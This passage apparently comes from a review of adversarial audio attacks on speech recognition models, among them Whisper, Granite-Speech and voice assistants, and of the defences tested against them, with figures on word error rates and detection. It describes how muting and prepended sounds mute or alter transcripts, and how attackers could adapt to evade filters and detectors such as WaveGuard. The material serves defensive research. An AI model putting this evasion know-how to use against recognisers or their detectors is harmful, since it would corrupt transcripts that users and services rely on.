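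The inner maximum is the worst perturbation within the limit for each utterance. No fixed or predictive perturbation within that limit can raise the loss further, so a recogniser that withstood the worst one would withstand those attacks too. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so Chiquier and colleagues approximated it with three gradient steps. They kept half of each training batch clean to preserve accuracy on unperturbed speech.

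The table shows the WER with each defence.

| Sound added to the speech | No defence | Denoiser | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 12.1% | 18.7% |
| Random noise, −20 dB | 47.1% | 12.2% | 19.3% |
| Online gradient attack | 20.5% | 27.7% | 22.5% |
| Predictive attack | 80.2% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Offline gradient attack | 100.9% | 28.0% | 82.8% |

Each defence removed about half of the predictive attack's effect. The attack added 34.9 percentage points to the clean WER with the denoiser and 33.8 with adversarial training, compared with 68.9 without a defence. On clean speech, the denoiser raised the WER by only 0.8 points, compared with 7.4 for adversarial training. Neither defence made the recogniser reliable under attack, since it still got roughly half the words wrong.

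For the denoiser test, Chiquier and colleagues retrained the generator with the denoiser between the perturbed speech and the recogniser, so the 47.0% result is for an attacker who knows the defence. They do not report how the original generator performed against the denoiser, so we can't tell how much the retraining helped.

An attacker who has the whole recording could use the generator's output and reach 47.0%, so the offline attack's 28.0% does not show that denoising stops such attackers. The offline attack ran for only 30 gradient steps, evidently too few to find a good perturbation through the denoiser.

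It is unclear whether Chiquier and colleagues retrained their generator against the adversarially trained recogniser. They say they did when describing the defence, but when discussing the results they say the attack stayed strong "even without retraining our own predictive model". If they did not retrain it, an adaptive attacker could probably push the WER above 52.5%. They also write that adversarial training lowered the WER under attack by 20.7 points and the CER by 31.6, but their results table implies reductions of 27.7 and 22.4.

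The recogniser was trained on gradient attacks rather than on the generator's output. A defender with a copy of the generator, or of a fixed perturbation, could train it on the exact sounds the attacker uses. Liu and colleagues proposed this defence for prepended sounds, training on many different examples, but did not test it. An attacker could respond by computing a new sound against the retrained recogniser.

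Adding a language model, which steers the output towards likely words, lowered the WER on clean speech to 9.6% but raised it under the predictive attack from 80.2% to 87.6%. Chiquier and colleagues found that the language model split garbled strings into several real words, which added insertion errors.

### Filtering and compression

Simple signal processing takes less computation than a denoising network. Li and colleagues tested four kinds as defences against AdvPulse, their attack that adds a half-second sound to the speech. They did not let the attacker adapt to the defences. The table gives some of the results for their two classifiers.

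| Processing | Commands: clean accuracy | Commands: attack success | Speakers: clean accuracy | Speakers: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Low-pass filter at 4 kHz | 87.5% | 98.0% | 72.0% | 90.2% |
| Rounding samples to multiples of 1,024 | 74.0% | 96.8% | 18.2% | 77.5% |
| MP3 compression | 88.0% | 98.0% | 52.6% | 26.3% |
| Down-sampling to 8 kHz | 88.0% | 97.9% | 11.7% | 10.5% |

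The attack on the command classifier remained effective against every defence tested. Down-sampling nearly eliminated the attack on the speaker classifier, reducing its success rate to 10.5%, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 11.7%. With ten possible speakers, both figures are close to chance.

Li and colleagues explain how an attacker could adapt, for example by keeping the sound below a filter's cutoff or by approximating the gradient of MP3 compression. They did not measure how well this would work.

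Mathov and colleagues measured how compression and other processing in ordinary calling software affected the perturbation. Of the ten main topics detected in clean speech, 10% were still detectable with the perturbation on the speaker's own computer, and 18% to 23% after the audio had passed through Skype, Zoom, Slack or Google Meet. The calling software therefore weakened the perturbation, but the perturbation still hid most topics. Random noise left 28% to 42% of the topics detectable after the same processing.

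Filtering had more effect on the muting sound for Whisper. Wong and Shen tested it on the smallest English-only model, with a 0.64-second sound limited to 0.005. A low-pass filter at 7 kHz reduced the share of muted clips from 100% to 35% and barely changed the WER on clean speech (from 56.9% to 56.2%). Many of the recovered transcripts must still have been poor, because the WER under attack was 79.5%. Mu-law compression, a telephony method that reduces each sample to 8 bits, left every clip muted.

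The results for other cutoffs make the filter look less dependable. The muting rate was 99.5% at 7.5 kHz, 35% at 7 kHz and 68.5% at 5.5 kHz. A lower cutoff weakens the high frequencies more, so removing them cannot fully explain the improvement at 7 kHz. The clean WER is also puzzling because it was about 37% for the same model in the study's other experiments.

Wong and Shen did not test an attacker who retrains the sound with the low-pass filter in place. Such retraining should be easy, because gradients pass through the filter. Liu and colleagues trained their over-the-air sounds with random limits on the frequency range, and most still worked when played through a loudspeaker. A fixed low-pass filter is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker who expects it.

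Liu and colleagues also found that steady white noise hardly affected GhostPrefix, which had been trained with such noise. They report that short bursts, such as clicks or claps, over the prepended sound noticeably lowered the success rate, but give no figures. They propose that a transcription service add bursts to the start of each stream, which would add some delay and somewhat reduce accuracy on clean speech. An attacker could respond by including bursts in training, as Liu and colleagues did with white noise.

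Beam search protected more than half of the clips on Granite-Speech from a 3.2-second muting sound, but an attacker can partly overcome this defence with a longer sound. Ma and colleagues muted 81.1% of clips with a 6.4-second sound. Even when a clip escaped muting, its transcript was sometimes unusable because the model invented text and repeated phrases.

### Detection by transcribing twice

A defender who cannot recover the speech may still be able to detect the attack. *WaveGuard* transcribes each recording $x$ twice, once as received and once after a transformation $g$ that slightly distorts it. It flags the recording if

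$$\mathrm{CER}\big(C(x),\; C(g(x))\big) > t$$

where $C$ gives the recogniser's transcript and $t$ is a threshold. Clean speech should produce nearly the same text both times, whereas a fragile perturbation may stop working after the distortion.

*WaveGuard* recreated the universal perturbation of Neekhara and colleagues with a limit of 400 and tested five transformations for detecting it. Detection accuracy ranged from 83% to 92% on equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings. The best transformation reduced the audio to 80 frequency bands and rebuilt a waveform from them. Carlini and Wagner's per-utterance attack was easier to detect, with accuracy between 98.5% and 100%. When a transformation defeats that attack, the transcript changes from the attacker's phrase to something close to the real sentence. A universal perturbation produces a garbled version of the original text, so the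 transcripts before and after the transformation differ less.

Even 92% accuracy would be too low for a service that rarely faces attacks. The researchers do not give separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms, but if both were 8% and one recording in 1,000 were attacked, the detector would raise about 87 false alarms for every attack it caught. However, the perturbation succeeded on only 81% of the recordings, so some of the missed attacks may have done little damage, and the test may slightly understate the detector's value.

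The researchers tested an adaptive attacker only with targeted per-utterance attacks. That attacker had to make both transcripts match the chosen phrase, and the band-reduction method was hard to defeat without clearly audible noise. An attacker using one fixed sound would have to make both transcripts match on every utterance, which should be harder if the aim is a garbled transcript with no particular wording.

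Muting avoids this difficulty, because two empty transcripts always match. In Wong and Shen's test, mu-law compression left every clip muted, so a detector that used it as the transformation would have missed all of them. A better check might flag recordings in which a separate speech detector finds speech but the recogniser outputs nothing. In Raina and colleagues' experiments, Whisper's own speech detector did not classify any attacked clip as silence, which suggests the check could work.

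No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a detector's detection and false-alarm rates for universal perturbations against speech recognisers. *MDD* (2025) reports detection rates at false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, but for attacks on systems that verify a speaker's identity. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists other defences for speech recognisers, including one that compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. A muting sound at the start of the recording could pass this test if the chosen part includes it, because both transcripts would be empty. Choosing a later part of the recording would avoid this problem.

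### Comparing several recognisers

Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing the same audio with several models, because their muting sounds rarely transferred between models. The survey lists one such system, MVP-EARS. Unlike a detector, a second recogniser could also supply the missing text. When GhostPrefix inserted a phrase into a voice assistant's transcript, for example, Zoom transcribed the same question without it.

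Computation grows with the number of models, and Raina and colleagues note that most deployed systems use only one. Recognisers also disagree about difficult clean speech, so a strict rule would cause false alarms. None of these studies measured the false alarm rate.

An attacker could adapt by training one sound against all the recognisers. Raina and colleagues muted two sizes of Whisper with the same sound, but never three. Liu and colleagues propose running a CTC decoder alongside a token-by-token one and rejecting the transcript if the two disagree. This combination might be harder to attack, because prepended sounds have not reliably replaced or erased whole transcripts on CTC models. Prepended sounds can insert a phrase on both types of model, but Liu and colleagues trained a separate sound for each model and did not test whether one sound could insert the same phrase on both.
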